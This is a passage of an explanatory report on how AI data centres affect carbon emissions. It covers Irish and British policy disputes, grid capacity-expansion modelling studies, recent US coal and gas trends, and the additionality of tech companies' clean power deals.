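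Opponents argued that planners had to compare the project's emissions with the room left under the ceiling and refuse it if it didn't fit. The High Court disagreed, according to William Fry's *Data Centres, Climate Obligations, and Mathematical Argument Limitations*, holding that planners must act consistently with climate law as far as practicable but still have a range of lawful decisions. It also gave weight to the developer's promise to buy renewable power. Judge Humphreys still questioned why such projects should "use the sky as an open sewer for free". In October, the Supreme Court refused to hear an appeal, according to The Irish Times' *Supreme Court rejects application to appeal plan for data centre in Ennis* (2026).

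Planners can still reject projects on climate grounds. A month earlier, a US company's data centre in County Mayo lost its planning permission over climate concerns, according to The Irish Times' *Data centre opposed by author Sally Rooney has planning overturned* (2026).

The other case challenges the connection policy itself. Friends of the Irish Environment, Friends of the Earth Ireland and ClientEarth sued the regulator in April 2026. They say the policy locks in gas and that the 80% rule leaves out electricity from a site's backup plant (ClientEarth's *Irish energy regulator sued over latest data centre decision* (2026)). The regulator says climate law gives it no power to cap data centres' emissions. At the hearing in November, its lawyers said its main job was to keep the grid supplied (The Irish Times' *Utilities regulator denies that it breached climate legislation with data centre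 framework* (2026)). If the regulator loses, it could have to weigh emissions when it decides who may connect.

### Britain: two estimates hundreds of times apart

Data centres use a little over 2% of Britain's electricity. The country closed its last coal power station in 2024, and wind and gas are now its largest sources of power. The Climate Change Act sets five-year carbon budgets on the way to net zero in 2050. The government also has a policy goal of an almost entirely clean power system by 2030, with emissions of 50 kg per MWh.

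In Britain, the dispute is over how much data centres will emit in 2035. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published an estimate in 2025 alongside its plan to expand computing. In its highest case, Britain would have 11.2 GW of AI data centres emitting 142,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, less than 0.05% of national emissions. The department attributed the low figure to efficient models and chips, and a cleaner grid.

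Josh Gabbatiss of the climate news site Carbon Brief checked this figure in *CO2 from UK data centres could be 'hundreds of times' higher* (2026). He assumed that the sites would run at 90% of full power, which comes to about 88 TWh a year, and that gas plants emit 400 kg per MWh. He then varied the share of electricity that came from gas. The table applies his method to the same 11.2 GW.

| Electricity supply | kg per MWh | Million tonnes a year | Multiple of the government's figure |
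|---|---|---|---|
| Implied by the government's figure | 1.6 | 0.14 | 1 |
| 5% gas, the rest carbon-free | 20 | 1.8 | 12 |
| Grid at the government's 2030 goal | 50 | 4.4 | 31 |
| 40% gas, the rest carbon-free | 160 | 14 | 100 |
| All gas | 400 | 35 | 250 |

Both estimates are based on 11.2 GW of capacity, so more efficient chips cannot explain the gap between them. The gap comes from different assumptions about how clean the electricity will be. The government's figure holds only if gas supplies about 0.4% of the power, equivalent to running the data centres on gas for about 35 hours a year. Even on a grid that met the 50 kg goal, the sites would have to run at about 3% of capacity to match the government's figure. That figure is also lower than the emissions that Google and others have estimated for single sites in planning applications.

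The "hundreds of times" in Carbon Brief's headline is possible only if gas supplies most of the electricity. That would take a large build-out of private gas plants or a failure of the clean power programme. Carbon Brief's 90% running rate may also be too high. Britain's existing 1.8 GW of data centres would use about 5% of the country's electricity at full power, but their share is just above 2%, which suggests that they average less than half of capacity. Halving the running rate would halve every Carbon Brief figure in the table, though a grid at 50 kg would still give about 15 times the government's estimate. Carbon Brief's highest figure, about 70 million tonnes, is based on gas powering existing sites plus another 20 GW whose developers have made a financial commitment.

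The department declined to explain its analysis to Gabbatiss. After he contacted officials there, they deleted the emissions assessment and said they were updating the model. A government spokesperson said its "AI growth zones" would steer data centres to areas with access to clean power. In the plan for its 2035 climate target, the government had said that its emissions projections did not include AI growth, although the energy secretary, Ed Miliband, has said that its forecasts of total electricity demand cover new data centres.

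Britain has no equivalent of Ireland's renewable rule, and some developers have reportedly turned to private gas supplies because they can't get a grid connection. Data centres make up about 73 GW of the connection queue, almost twice the country's average electricity demand. In August 2026 the energy regulator, Ofgem, proposed a commitment fee to remove projects that are unlikely to go ahead, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke (2026). A shorter queue would give serious developers less reason to burn their own gas.

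### The same site on three grids

A data centre does more harm by leaving the grid where the grid is cleaner. The table shows a year's emissions for the 100 MW site at full power, both on average grid power and on its own combined-cycle plant, which would emit about 350,000 tonnes.

| | Grid intensity, kg per MWh | Grid power, tonnes a year | Extra emissions from on-site gas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virginia (US average) | 369 | 323,000 | 8% |
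| Ireland | 301 | 264,000 | 33% |
| Britain, if it meets its 2030 goal | 50 | 44,000 | 700% |

These are average figures. As in Texas, existing gas plants would probably supply much of the extra power at first, so the site's marginal emissions would differ much less between the three places. The differences grow as each country or state decides what to build next, and climate laws affect those decisions.

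Ireland has the tightest national limits, but its courts have not made them binding on individual projects, and its regulator lets new sites rely on gas for their first six years. Virginia's deadline is nearly two decades away and seems to leave out plants that developers build for themselves. Britain has the most to lose from on-site gas, because private plants would replace power from a grid that should soon be very clean. Its carbon budgets would count the emissions, but no rule for data centres prevents them.

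## Does data centre demand raise emissions from the whole power sector?

Carbon dioxide emissions from power plants in the United States rose 4% in 2025. The increase came from coal plants, while emissions from other plants fell overall. Data centres and the weather both pushed up electricity demand that year, and expensive gas made coal plants run more. Researchers use computer models to estimate what the grid would have emitted without data centres. In nearly all of these models, growth in data centres makes emissions higher than they would otherwise be. Whether total emissions rise or fall also depends on what else happens on the grid.

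### How a capacity-expansion model works

A capacity-expansion model finds the cheapest mix of power plants to build and run to meet a forecast demand. Lee, Agustin and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Capacity Expansion under Data Centers and Electrified Manufacturing Large Loads*, describe a typical one for an artificial grid that resembles ERCOT's. It minimises a single sum:

total cost = new plants, batteries and power lines + fuel and other running costs

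The cheapest answer has to satisfy several constraints:

- In every hour, supply must equal demand at each point on the grid, and no line can carry more than its limit.
- A plant cannot exceed its capacity, and wind and solar farms produce only what the weather allows in that hour.
- Coal and gas plants can change their output only so fast.
- New equipment counts only once construction ends, so a gas plant that takes four years to build and is ordered in 2026 supplies nothing before 2030.

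Solving this for every hour of several decades would take too much computing, so most models use a few typical days for each season or year.

Researchers find the effect of data centres by running the model with and without the extra demand and taking the difference in emissions. Suppose a 1,000 MW data centre joins a grid where a coal plant of the same size is about to close. Keeping the coal plant open costs $40 per MWh, a new gas plant costs $55, and new wind farms cost $50, or $35 with a tax credit. Without the data centre, the coal plant closes. With the data centre and no tax credit, the coal plant stays open because it is the cheapest option, and emissions are about 7.9 million tonnes a year higher. With the tax credit, wind is cheapest. If builders can finish only enough wind farms to supply 40% of the load by 2030, coal supplies the rest, and emissions are 4.7 million tonnes a year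 higher than without the data centre.

Multiplying the data centre's electricity by the US average of 369 kg per MWh gives 3.2 million tonnes in both cases. That method does not account for a coal plant that stays open or a wind farm that gets built. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (2026) uses a more detailed version, which assigns the emissions of existing power plants to large data centres. Its central estimate is 44.6 million tonnes from 81.8 TWh. Its low and high cases, 36.9 and 53.8 million tonnes, assume different running rates but the same 545 kg per MWh.

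### The study behind the 30% figure

The claim that data centres could raise US power-sector emissions by 30% comes from *Electricity Grid Impacts of Rising Demand from Data Centers* (Wade, Blackhurst and colleagues, 2025), a study from the Open Energy Outlook, a joint project of Carnegie Mellon University and North Carolina State University. The study compared a future in which demand from data centres and cryptocurrency mines grows with one in which it stays flat. The growth added 275 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2030. Because the figure includes cryptocurrency mining, it overstates the effect of data centres alone.

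Much of the increase came from coal plants that would otherwise have closed. More than 25 GW of them stayed open, largely to serve data centres. If those plants ran half the time, they would emit about 100 million tonnes a year, over a third of the total.

The extra emissions often occurred far from the data centres. Virginia's growing demand drew in coal power from the western part of PJM's grid, where emissions rose from 420 to 480 kg per MWh. A state law that limits emissions from Virginia's own power plants would not cover that increase. In Texas, new power lines brought wind power to the data centres instead.

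The researchers ran their model while the tax credits of the Inflation Reduction Act, the main US climate law of 2022, were still in force. Congress cut back the wind and solar credits soon afterwards. Several of the same researchers published a longer study in May 2026, summarised in NC State's *Data Centers Are Driving Up Power Bills* (2026). The new study covers 26 regions and finds an increase of up to 28% by 2030. Coal power again rebounds in Northern Virginia, but Texas now meets the growth mainly with gas. The loss of the tax credits probably explains part of that change, though the two studies may differ in other ways.

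### Other estimates for the United States

*Data Center Power Play* (Clemmer, Chavez and colleagues, 2026) is a study for the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group that campaigns for clean energy. It used ReEDS, a capacity-expansion model from a US government laboratory, and assumed that developers would build only half of the announced data centre capacity, because many announced data centres will never open. Under current policies, it projected that growth in data centres would raise power-sector emissions by 229 million tonnes a year by 2035, or 19%. With faster growth, the increase was 342 million tonnes, or 29%. Gas and coal plants supplied more than 60% of the extra power in the main case. In BloombergNEF's outlook, fossil fuels supply almost two-thirds of the added generation.

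*The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers* (Carter, King and colleagues, 2026), by the research firm Rhodium Group, compares fast growth in data centres with moderate growth rather than with no growth. Data centres use 14% of US electricity in 2030 in the fast case and 10% in the moderate one. Few new plants can open by then beyond those already planned, so existing coal and gas plants supply 55 to 85% of the extra electricity. Emissions in 2030 are about a tenth higher in the fast case than in the moderate one.

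By 2035 companies have had time to build more generating capacity. If clean technology gets cheaper and fossil fuels stay fairly expensive, most of the new capacity is solar and wind, and the extra demand raises power sector emissions by 6%. With very cheap gas and slower progress in clean technology, the increase is 13%.

### What drives the results

#### Tax credits and gas prices

Tax credits make the largest difference in Clemmer's study. With the 2022 credits restored, power-sector emissions in 2035 were 33% lower than in 2026, even though demand from data centres more than doubled. Without the credits, they were 1% higher. Even with the credits, coal and gas still supplied nearly half of the data centres' power until 2032, because new wind and solar farms take time to build.

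NC State reports that cheap gas lowers emissions in the absence of data centres, because gas plants displace coal plants. Data centre demand then brings the idle coal plants back into use, so the increase in emissions is large. When gas is expensive, wind and solar are the cheaper way to meet new demand, and the increase is smaller. A low estimate of data centres' extra emissions therefore doesn't mean that the grid is cleaner overall.

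#### How fast companies can build

Carter and colleagues included the shortage of gas turbines in their model. Clemmer and colleagues left out the shortage and recent increases in turbine prices, and their results include more than 90 GW of new gas plants between 2026 and 2035. They acknowledge that gas could contribute less in reality. Less gas power would cut emissions if solar farms replaced it, but raise them if old coal plants did.

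Lee and colleagues modelled a Texas-like grid in which data centres used 17.5% of the electricity by the seventh year and electrified oil refineries used another 4.7%. The cheapest plan increased generating capacity by 84%. It started with solar farms, because they take the least time to build, and used gas plants and batteries to balance them. When the researchers assumed longer construction times for gas plants, the plan included more wind, solar and power lines instead.

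#### The choices that the researchers allow

In *Impact of Data Center Load on Co-Optimized Generation and Transmission Expansion Planning*, Wan, Li and Kwon (2026) added 500 MW of data centres to a small test grid that engineers often use to compare methods. Without the data centres, the cheapest 15-year plan needed only one new power line, costing $85 million. With them, it needed a 400 MW gas plant instead, costing $368 million. Coal, gas and other fuel-burning plants supplied almost all the extra electricity, and the total cost of the system rose by 62%.

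The model allowed only combined-cycle gas plants and power lines to be built, so this result does not show that gas is the best way to serve data centres in general. The grid's wind and solar farms had a fixed size and were already selling nearly everything they produced, so the extra power had to come from fuel. The result is more useful for showing that a power plant in the right place can replace a new line.

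Shao, Yu and Wong (2025), in *Stochastic Long-Term Joint Decarbonization Planning for Power Systems and Data Centers*, modelled a wider set of decisions. They jointly optimised where to put data centres in PJM's territory over 15 years, which power plants, batteries and lines to build, and which coal plants to close. The model minimised both emissions and cost, and did not allow new coal plants. In their results, the grid could support data centres with a peak demand of 55 GW, and the best locations were Virginia and northern Illinois.

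In one modelling study, planning the data centres and the grid together cut emissions by 5.6% and operating costs by 8.3% compared with planning them separately. Those savings are small, given that the model assumes one planner controls everything. In PJM's territory, data centre developers, power companies and state regulators decide separately. The study measures only the benefit of coordination, so it doesn't show how much the data centres themselves add to emissions.

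#### Flexible data centres

Data centres that cut their demand during shortages can connect to the grid before companies build new power plants. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom* (Johnson, Blanford and Bistline, 2026) tests how this affects emissions by adding 10 to 150 GW of constant demand to a 16-region model of the US grid. In one set of runs, the power plants stayed as they were in 2024 and data centres cut their demand when supply ran short. In the other, companies could build new plants.

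The extra electricity emitted more carbon dioxide per MWh than the existing grid's average in both sets. Allowing new plants cut its emissions per MWh by up to 24%, because efficient new gas plants and solar farms replaced generation from old coal and gas plants. For 25 GW of new demand, the cheapest plan was 11.3 GW of solar, 7.5 GW of gas and very little wind. Above 50 GW, gas made up most of the new capacity. Flexibility speeds up connections, but it raises emissions if it is used instead of building cleaner plants.

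Flexible data centres also need a lot of backup power, even though their cuts add up to little electricity over a year. When the model added 50 GW of data centres, they cut less than 0.1% of their yearly electricity use, in line with the Duke University study's estimates. But in 14 of the 16 regions, they had to cut more than 90% of their demand in at least one hour, whereas pausing computing in the Phoenix trial cut demand by 25%. Most sites would therefore need batteries or generators for their full load, and the study's emissions figures leave out those generators' emissions. At 50 GW the cuts lasted no more than 20 hours a year in any region, so even diesel engines would add little carbon dioxide.

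Those results assume that developers put data centres where the grid has room. But in the region that includes Virginia, developers plan about 13 GW by 2030, and the grid there has room for less than 4 GW by the study's measure. Without new power plants, data centres there would have to cut demand during more than 550 hours a year. Utilities in such places have a stronger reason to build gas plants or keep coal plants open.

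### Why one study shows a rise and another a fall

Studies that seem to contradict each other often make different comparisons. A 30% increase can mean 30% above today's emissions or 30% above a future without data centre growth. Wade's figure uses the second comparison. If 275 million tonnes is a 30% increase, emissions in 2030 would be about 920 million tonnes without the growth and 1,190 million with it. The higher total is still about 20% less than US power plants emitted in 2025.

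| Study | Compared with | Year | Effect of the extra demand | Total emissions with the extra demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wade and colleagues | No growth in data centres or cryptocurrency mining | 2030 | 30% higher | About 20% below 2025 |
| Clemmer and colleagues, current policies | No growth in data centres | 2035 | 19% higher | 1% above 2026 |
| Carter and colleagues | Moderate growth in data centres | 2030 | About 10% higher | 8 to 11% below 2024 |
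| Carter and colleagues | Moderate growth in data centres | 2035 | 6 to 13% higher | 6 to 22% below 2024 |

Carter's study projects that data centres will raise emissions, but also that total emissions will fall. The fall, shown in the last column, comes from coal plants closing and from wind and solar farms that companies would build even without data centres. The relevant number for a climate target is the gap between total emissions and the target, which data centres widen in every row.

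Carter's fast case implies that US data centres will use about 700 TWh in 2030, while the IEA expects 426 TWh. If the IEA is right, that case overstates the effect on emissions. Clemmer and colleagues note that utilities earn a guaranteed return on what they build, which gives them a reason to overestimate demand.

Least-cost models also leave out decisions that companies make for reasons other than cost. ReEDS does not include technology companies that pay extra to restart a nuclear plant, which would lower the emissions estimates, or developers who install gas turbines on site because they cannot wait for a grid connection, which would usually raise them. It also leaves out the political obstacles that wind and solar farms have faced since 2025.

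### What happened in 2025

US power plants emitted 1,485 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, 58 million more than in 2024, according to the EIA's *U.S. Energy-Related Carbon Dioxide Emissions, 2025* (2026). The second-to-last row of the table is the remainder after the listed sources.

| Source | Change in electricity, TWh | Change in carbon dioxide, million tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Coal | +85 | +78 |
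| Gas | −64 | −23 |
| Solar | +75 | 0 |
| Wind | +12 | 0 |
| Everything else | about +11 | about +3 |
| Total | +119 | +58 |

Wind and solar farms covered almost three-quarters of the growth in generation. Coal and gas plants together produced only 21 TWh more than in 2024. If that increase had all come from gas, emissions would have risen by about 8 million tonnes. Instead, coal plants supplied all of it and also replaced 64 TWh of gas power, which added roughly 47 million tonnes.

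The main reason was the price of gas, which rose by 58% at Henry Hub, the main US trading point, according to *Preliminary US Greenhouse Gas Emissions Estimates for 2025* (Gaffney and King, 2026). A cold winter increased the demand for heating, and the country exported more liquefied gas. Coal became the cheaper fuel for many power companies.

Data centre demand still mattered, because the grid would have needed less coal without it. IEA figures suggest that US data centres used about 41 TWh more in 2025 than in 2024, a third of the growth in generation. Generating that electricity would have emitted about 15 million tonnes if it came from gas plants, or about 38 million if it came from coal plants. Growth in data centres could therefore account for between a quarter and two-thirds of the rise in emissions. This share cannot be added to the share attributed to gas prices, since the same coal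 plant may have run both because demand was high and because gas was expensive.

Kay, Reaser and Taylor (2026), researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, estimated in *Processing Power* how much all data centres, old and new, add to the power sector's emissions. They simulated the hourly output of 3,368 coal, gas and oil units with and without the data centres' demand. By 2025, data centres were adding 5 to 16 million tons of carbon dioxide a month, or about 60 to 190 million a year. In New England and California, nearly all the extra power came from gas plants, while coal plants supplied a large share in the upper Midwest.

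The Dallas range is wide because companies rarely disclose how much of their data centres' capacity they use. The top end assumes that every site runs at full capacity all the time, which the researchers call highly unlikely. Their dispatch model also simulates only which existing plants run, not the building or closing of plants. It assumes that every wind and solar farm would exist without data centres. That is fair for one year's growth, but it probably overstates the effect of data centres that have been buying power for a decade.

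### What changed in 2026

In Latitude Media's *US emissions jumped in 2025 as more coal met power demand*, Michael Gaffney of Rhodium Group called the 2025 US emissions figures "part signal, part noise". The noise was the weather's effect on heating, and the signal was how the grid met growing demand. Data for 2026 suggest that some of the power sector's increase was also noise.

Generation is on course to grow by 2.7% in 2026, or about 115 TWh, almost the same amount as in 2025. But coal use is falling. EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), published in November, gives these figures for the whole economy, in which power plants burn about 90% of the coal:

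| Year | US coal use, million short tons |
|---|---|
| 2024 | 411 |
| 2025 | 451 |
| 2026 (forecast) | 419 |
| 2027 (forecast) | 398 |

EIA attributes the fall in 2026 to new wind and solar farms and to gas prices for power plants, which were 9% lower in the second and third quarters than a year earlier. Coal power emitted 750 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, according to EIA's *What are U.S. energy-related carbon dioxide emissions by source and sector?*. A 7% fall would cut emissions by about 50 million tonnes, nearly as much as the whole power sector's emissions rose the year before. If gas plants run more, their emissions will offset part of that cut.

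The two years show that growing demand does not by itself determine whether emissions rise, but it does slow their decline. Without the extra 115 TWh in 2026, coal and gas plants could have generated that much less electricity, cutting emissions by a further 40 to 105 million tonnes.

### Coal plants that stayed open

Data centres have a longer-lasting effect on emissions when they keep a coal plant open. At the start of 2025, owners planned to close 8.5 GW of US coal plants that year. They closed only 2.6 GW, the least since 2010, according to EIA's *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026). They postponed closing another 4.8 GW and cancelled plans to close 1.1 GW.

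Coal power jumped in 2025 because the existing fleet ran more. These delays did not cause the jump, since the plants had been running in 2024 too. Argus Media's *EIA further lowers US coal power 2-year outlook* (2026) puts coal output at 733 TWh in 2025, about 49% of what the fleet could produce at full power, up from 43% the year before. The delays matter more for later years. At the 2025 running rate, the 5.9 GW that stayed open would generate about 25 TWh and emit 23 million tonnes a year. New gas plants would emit less than half as much for the same electricity, and wind or solar farms almost nothing.

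Gaffney and King attribute the delayed coal closures to utilities wanting the plants for rising demand and to Department of Energy orders that kept some of them open. Clemmer and colleagues cite a review of 75 utilities' long-term plans, in which many utilities gave data centre growth as a reason to delay coal closures or build gas plants. The plans are evidence of what utilities tell their regulators, but they don't prove that the same plants would have closed on time without data centres, because high gas prices also made coal plants more profitable to keep.

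The federal orders use the same emergency power as the 2026 orders on backup generators. The best-known ones apply to the Campbell coal plant in Michigan, which its owner had planned to close in 2025. On 11 September 2026, a federal appeals court struck down one of the Campbell orders, ruling 3–0 that the Department of Energy had exceeded its authority (Gearino, Gopal and Lavelle, 2026, *Court Rules Against Trump Order to Keep Costly Michigan Coal Plant Running*). The judges found that the department had defined an emergency so broadly that it could intervene often without a legal basis and unsettle the energy market (Howland, 2026, *Court rejects DOE ‘emergency’ order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*).

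In November the department issued a seventh order for the plant anyway. Walton (2026) reports in *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order* that the owner says it has spent more than $300 million to keep the plant open. Gaffney and King judge that the orders added only modestly to coal power in 2025 because they covered only a few plants. Their effect will grow if the department keeps renewing them as more closure dates pass.

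Owners still plan to close 13 GW of coal plants by the end of 2027, but past plans have been a poor guide. In 2025, owners planned to close 12.3 GW of capacity across all fuels and closed 4.6 GW, according to EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026). If coal closures slip as much as they did in 2025, only about 4 GW of the 13 GW will close on time.

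### Does gas replace coal?

The gas industry argues that new gas plants help the climate by displacing coal plants, which emit more than twice as much carbon dioxide per MWh as combined-cycle gas plants. Gas plants have indeed outcompeted coal plants for most of the past two decades, as Canary Media notes, and US coal power fell by 64% between its 2007 peak and 2025. Wind and solar farms contributed to the later part of that fall.

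The argument also holds in some of the models. In Johnson's model, when companies can build efficient new gas plants, they displace generation from old coal plants. In Northern Virginia, where coal power rebounds to serve data centres, a new gas plant on the grid would probably emit less than the coal plants that would otherwise run.

However, coal plants are closing much more slowly than before. Owners closed an average of 9.8 GW a year over the decade before 2024, 4.0 GW in 2024, according to EIA, and 2.6 GW in 2025. If the gas plants that data centres bring were replacing coal, closures should not have slowed. Developers announced a record number of gas projects during the same period, but few are running yet, so these figures cannot show what the projects will do once they open. The figures do show that rising demand is keeping coal plants open while utilities wait for new capacity.

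Coal can also take market share from gas, as it did in 2025 when gas became more expensive. EIA forecasts that coal's share of electricity will fall again in 2026 and 2027, with wind and solar making up the difference while gas stays at about 40%. Cheaper gas helps limit coal generation, but most of the new electricity is coming from other sources.

The argument that gas replaces coal is weakest for off-grid gas plants at data centres, because all their output goes to new demand and no coal plant closes as a result. At most, such a plant avoids some coal power that the grid would have used to supply the site. That benefit ends once the grid could have supplied the site with power cleaner than gas, but the plant can run for decades.

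Unlike an off-grid plant, a gas plant on the grid can run less as the grid gets cleaner. In Clemmer and colleagues' model run with strong climate policies, the average output of gas plants without carbon capture falls from 36% of their maximum in 2026 to 6% in 2050, when they serve mainly as a reserve for weeks with little wind or sun.

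## Can AI speed up the move to clean energy?

AI could help the shift to clean energy in two ways. Technology companies buy large amounts of clean power, which can lead to the building of wind farms, reactors and geothermal plants that nobody else would pay for. People can also use AI to cut emissions elsewhere, for example by running grids, factories or buildings more efficiently.

### What technology companies are buying

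Technology companies signed about 40% of the world's corporate power purchase agreements for renewables in 2025, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The IEA expects their contracted renewable electricity to equal half of commercial data centres' electricity use by 2027, up from less than a fifth in 2021.

These contracts are small next to clean energy's setbacks in the United States. Thomas reported that by early December 2025, American developers had cancelled 266 GW of power projects that year, and clean energy made up 93% of the cancellations. Google, one of the biggest buyers, has signed contracts for just over 22 GW of clean power in all. Many of the cancelled projects were early plans that might have failed anyway.

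Technology companies have also signed deals for power sources that run day and night. Few of these are producing electricity yet:

| Source | Operating in early December 2026 | In preparation | Contracted or announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restarted US reactors | None | Palisades, 805 MW; Crane, 835 MW | Duane Arnold, about 610 MW |
| Small modular reactors | None | First units expected around 2030 | 45 GW |
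| Fervo's Cape Station (geothermal) | 33 MW | About 67 MW | 900 MW |

The 45 GW of small modular reactors, which companies plan to build largely in factories, is up from 25 GW at the end of 2024. Most of the deals are conditional offtake agreements, in which a buyer promises to take the power if the developer meets certain terms, and some are only memoranda of understanding. The IEA's list of recent announcements includes one from Deep Fission to supply 12.5 GW to data centres and other large customers. If the agency counted it in full, that announcement accounts for more than half of the 20 GW increase.

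45 GW of small reactors running 90% of the time would generate about 355 TWh a year, more than a third of the electricity the IEA expects data centres to use in 2030. But the IEA expects nuclear power for data centres to grow by only about 45 TWh by then, so the small reactors can mainly affect emissions after 2030.

Restarting closed reactors is faster. The US government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three plants, according to ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026), although no commercial reactor is known to have generated power again after decommissioning began. Palisades in Michigan is the furthest along. Its owner, Holtec, paused fuel loading in September when a fuel assembly tilted. By 30 November all 204 assemblies were in place, but the reactor still had to pass tests before starting up, according to World Nuclear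 News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026).

Microsoft has agreed to buy the output of Crane, the former Three Mile Island unit 1, which should return in 2027. Google has a 25-year contract with Duane Arnold in Iowa. If both nuclear plants run 90% of the time, they will generate about 11 TWh a year and avoid roughly 4.6 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, assuming they replace gas power that emits 400 kg per MWh. That gain is much smaller than the 63 to 114 million tonnes a year that the on-site gas plants the IEA expects in 2030 would emit if they ran full-time.

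Enhanced geothermal plants pump water through cracks that engineers open in deep, hot rock, then use the heat to drive a turbine. Fervo Energy started commercial operation of its first 33 MW unit at Cape Station in Utah on 30 September 2026. It plans two more units in the first phase, according to EconoTimes' *Fervo Energy Company Declares First Cape Station Unit Operational* (2026). Google backed Fervo's earlier pilot plant, which has supplied the grid since 2023. Patel (2026), in *Fervo's Cape Station Starts Commercial Operations, Marking Major Enhanced Geothermal Milestone*, cautions that technical, economic and operational problems must still be solved before the technology can scale.

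Data centres may help batteries more than any other technology in the next few years, because AI sites need them anyway to smooth swings in power demand. The IEA projects 20 to 25 GW of batteries inside data centres by 2030. One operator has also signed a contract for a battery project that would store four times as much energy as the previous largest.

### Would the plant have been built anyway?

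The deals above differ widely in their additionality.

Crane and Duane Arnold score well. Both had closed because their power cost too much, and technology companies are now paying a premium for it. Small reactors and advanced geothermal plants could score even better, because an early buyer may lower the cost for later ones if developers finish the plants.

Buying power from a reactor that is already running is the weakest case for AI speeding up the move to clean energy. In 2025 Amazon agreed to buy up to 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. If Amazon takes all of it 90% of the time, other customers will lose access to about 15 TWh a year. Replacing that with gas power at 400 kg of CO2 per MWh would emit about 6 million tonnes a year, yet Amazon could still report nearly zero emissions for the power it bought. The deal would have a climate benefit if the plant would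 otherwise have closed, or if the owner uses the income to increase its output.

Google's $3 billion deal to keep ageing hydroelectric dams running in Pennsylvania falls between these cases, since its value depends on how soon the dams would otherwise have shut down. Google has also promoted the "clean transition tariff", which lets large customers fund advanced technologies through a utility. Latitude Media's *hyperscalers say gas is a bridge* describes the tariff as a novel structure. The tariff makes additionality easier to argue, because the customer pays for a plant that the utility would have considered too expensive.

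New wind and solar farms are harder to judge. A long contract often helps a developer get a bank loan, but these farms are now cheap enough that another buyer might have signed instead. A shortage of grid connections can also mean that one company's farm takes the place of another's.

### Matching by the year and by the hour

A simple day shows what yearly matching of clean power purchases can hide.

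The 100 MW example site uses 2,400 MWh a day. Its owner pays for a new solar farm that produces 300 MW for eight hours a day, or 2,400 MWh. The site uses 800 MWh of this solar power during those hours, and the other 1,600 MWh goes to the grid. For the remaining sixteen hours, gas plants that emit 400 kg of CO2 per MWh supply the site. They emit 640 tonnes a day, or about 234,000 tonnes a year, while the company's emissions accounts show zero.

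The purchase has no effect on the night-time emissions. Whether it makes up for them depends on what the surplus solar power does at midday:

| Case | Gas emissions caused by the site | Emissions avoided by the surplus | Net, tonnes a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gas plants turn down at midday | 640 | 640 | 0 |
| The grid already has more solar power than it can use | 640 | 0 | 640 |
| The solar farm would have been built anyway | 960 | 0 | 960 |

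In the first case, yearly matching works as claimed. The second case becomes more common as a grid adds solar farms. In the third, the site's entire 2,400 MWh is extra demand, and gas plants supply all of it.

To match its use hour by hour, the company could add a battery that delivers 1,600 MWh at night. If the battery loses 15% of the energy it stores, the solar farm has to grow to about 335 MW. The company then needs no power from the gas plants. But hourly matching doesn't solve the third case, because a company can match every hour with power from existing farms.

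Qingyu Xu, Jesse Jenkins and colleagues at Princeton University tested yearly and hourly matching with a capacity-expansion model and published the results in *Joule* in 2024. In the model, yearly matching with wind and solar power barely changed the grid's long-run emissions, because the farms that companies paid for mostly replaced farms the market would have built anyway. Hourly matching cut emissions because it forced buyers to pay for storage and for clean plants that can run at any time, which the market would not have built yet.

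Matching a buyer's electricity use with clean power hour by hour costs more than matching it over a year. Iegor Riepin and Tom Brown of the Technical University of Berlin modelled European grids and found that covering 90 to 95% of use this way cost only slightly more. The last few per cent were far more expensive unless the buyer could use long-duration storage or clean plants that don't depend on the weather.

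The Princeton result depends on the assumption that developers build every profitable wind and solar farm. Where they struggle to get loans, a yearly contract could add more clean power than the model shows. Hourly matching could achieve less than the model shows if its cost puts buyers off. Even so, yearly matching is weak evidence that a data centre has no effect on emissions. Google has pledged to meet the much harder goal of running on carbon-free power around the clock by 2030, but its growing demand threatens that pledge, according to Canary Media's *Google plans to build gigawatts of clean power and data centers together*.

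### Fast power without an on-site gas plant

At some sites, Google has found a way to avoid the queue for grid connections without building a gas plant. In West Texas it plans an 850 MW data centre beside 600 MW of solar and 945 MW of wind power that the power company AES is developing. The data centre will use the grid connection AES had already secured for the project, as Cleanview's *Google Is Proving You Don't Need On-Site Gas to Build Large* explains. A recent rule change in Texas allows this. Cleanview estimates that Google will get power in 18 months, compared with more than five years in the ordinary queue.

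Based on their capacities, the wind and solar farms next to the site probably supply less of its power than Cleanview implies when it describes the site as powered "almost entirely" by them. If the solar farm averages 28% of its maximum output and the wind farm 40%, which are typical for the area, together they average about 546 MW. That is 64% of what the data centre would use at full power, or 80% if it averages 680 MW. The share they supply would be lower still, because some of their output would come when the site cannot use it, and the grid has to supply the rest.

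The climate benefit depends on whether AES would have built the farms without Google. At full power the site uses about 7.4 TWh a year. If AES would not have built them, the grid's existing plants supply about 2.7 TWh of that and emit roughly 1.8 million tonnes of CO2e, at 680 kg per MWh for extra power in Texas. On-site simple-cycle turbines would emit about 5.2 million tonnes. But AES spent years securing the grid connection, so it might have built the farms anyway and sold the power to other customers. In that case the data centre adds about 5 million tonnes, almost as much as the turbines would.

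This approach needs a wind or solar project that is far along and has a grid connection, and the number of such projects is limited. Google expects to bring nearly 2 GW of data centres online this way in 2027 and 2028, which is substantial compared with the roughly 3 GW of on-site gas power that should be running across the country by the end of 2026.

Google is also considering gas. Its partner Crusoe plans the 933 MW plant at the Goodnight campus in Texas to supply two buildings that would have no grid connection. In April 2026 Google said it had not signed a contract for the plant's power, according to Cleanview's *Google Is Considering Natural Gas Without Carbon Capture*. Axios' *Google eyes natural gas as AI power demand outpaces clean energy* (2026) reports that the campus would also have a wind farm. A company that can avoid on-site gas at one data centre may therefore still use it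 at another.

#### Solar and batteries, with gas in reserve

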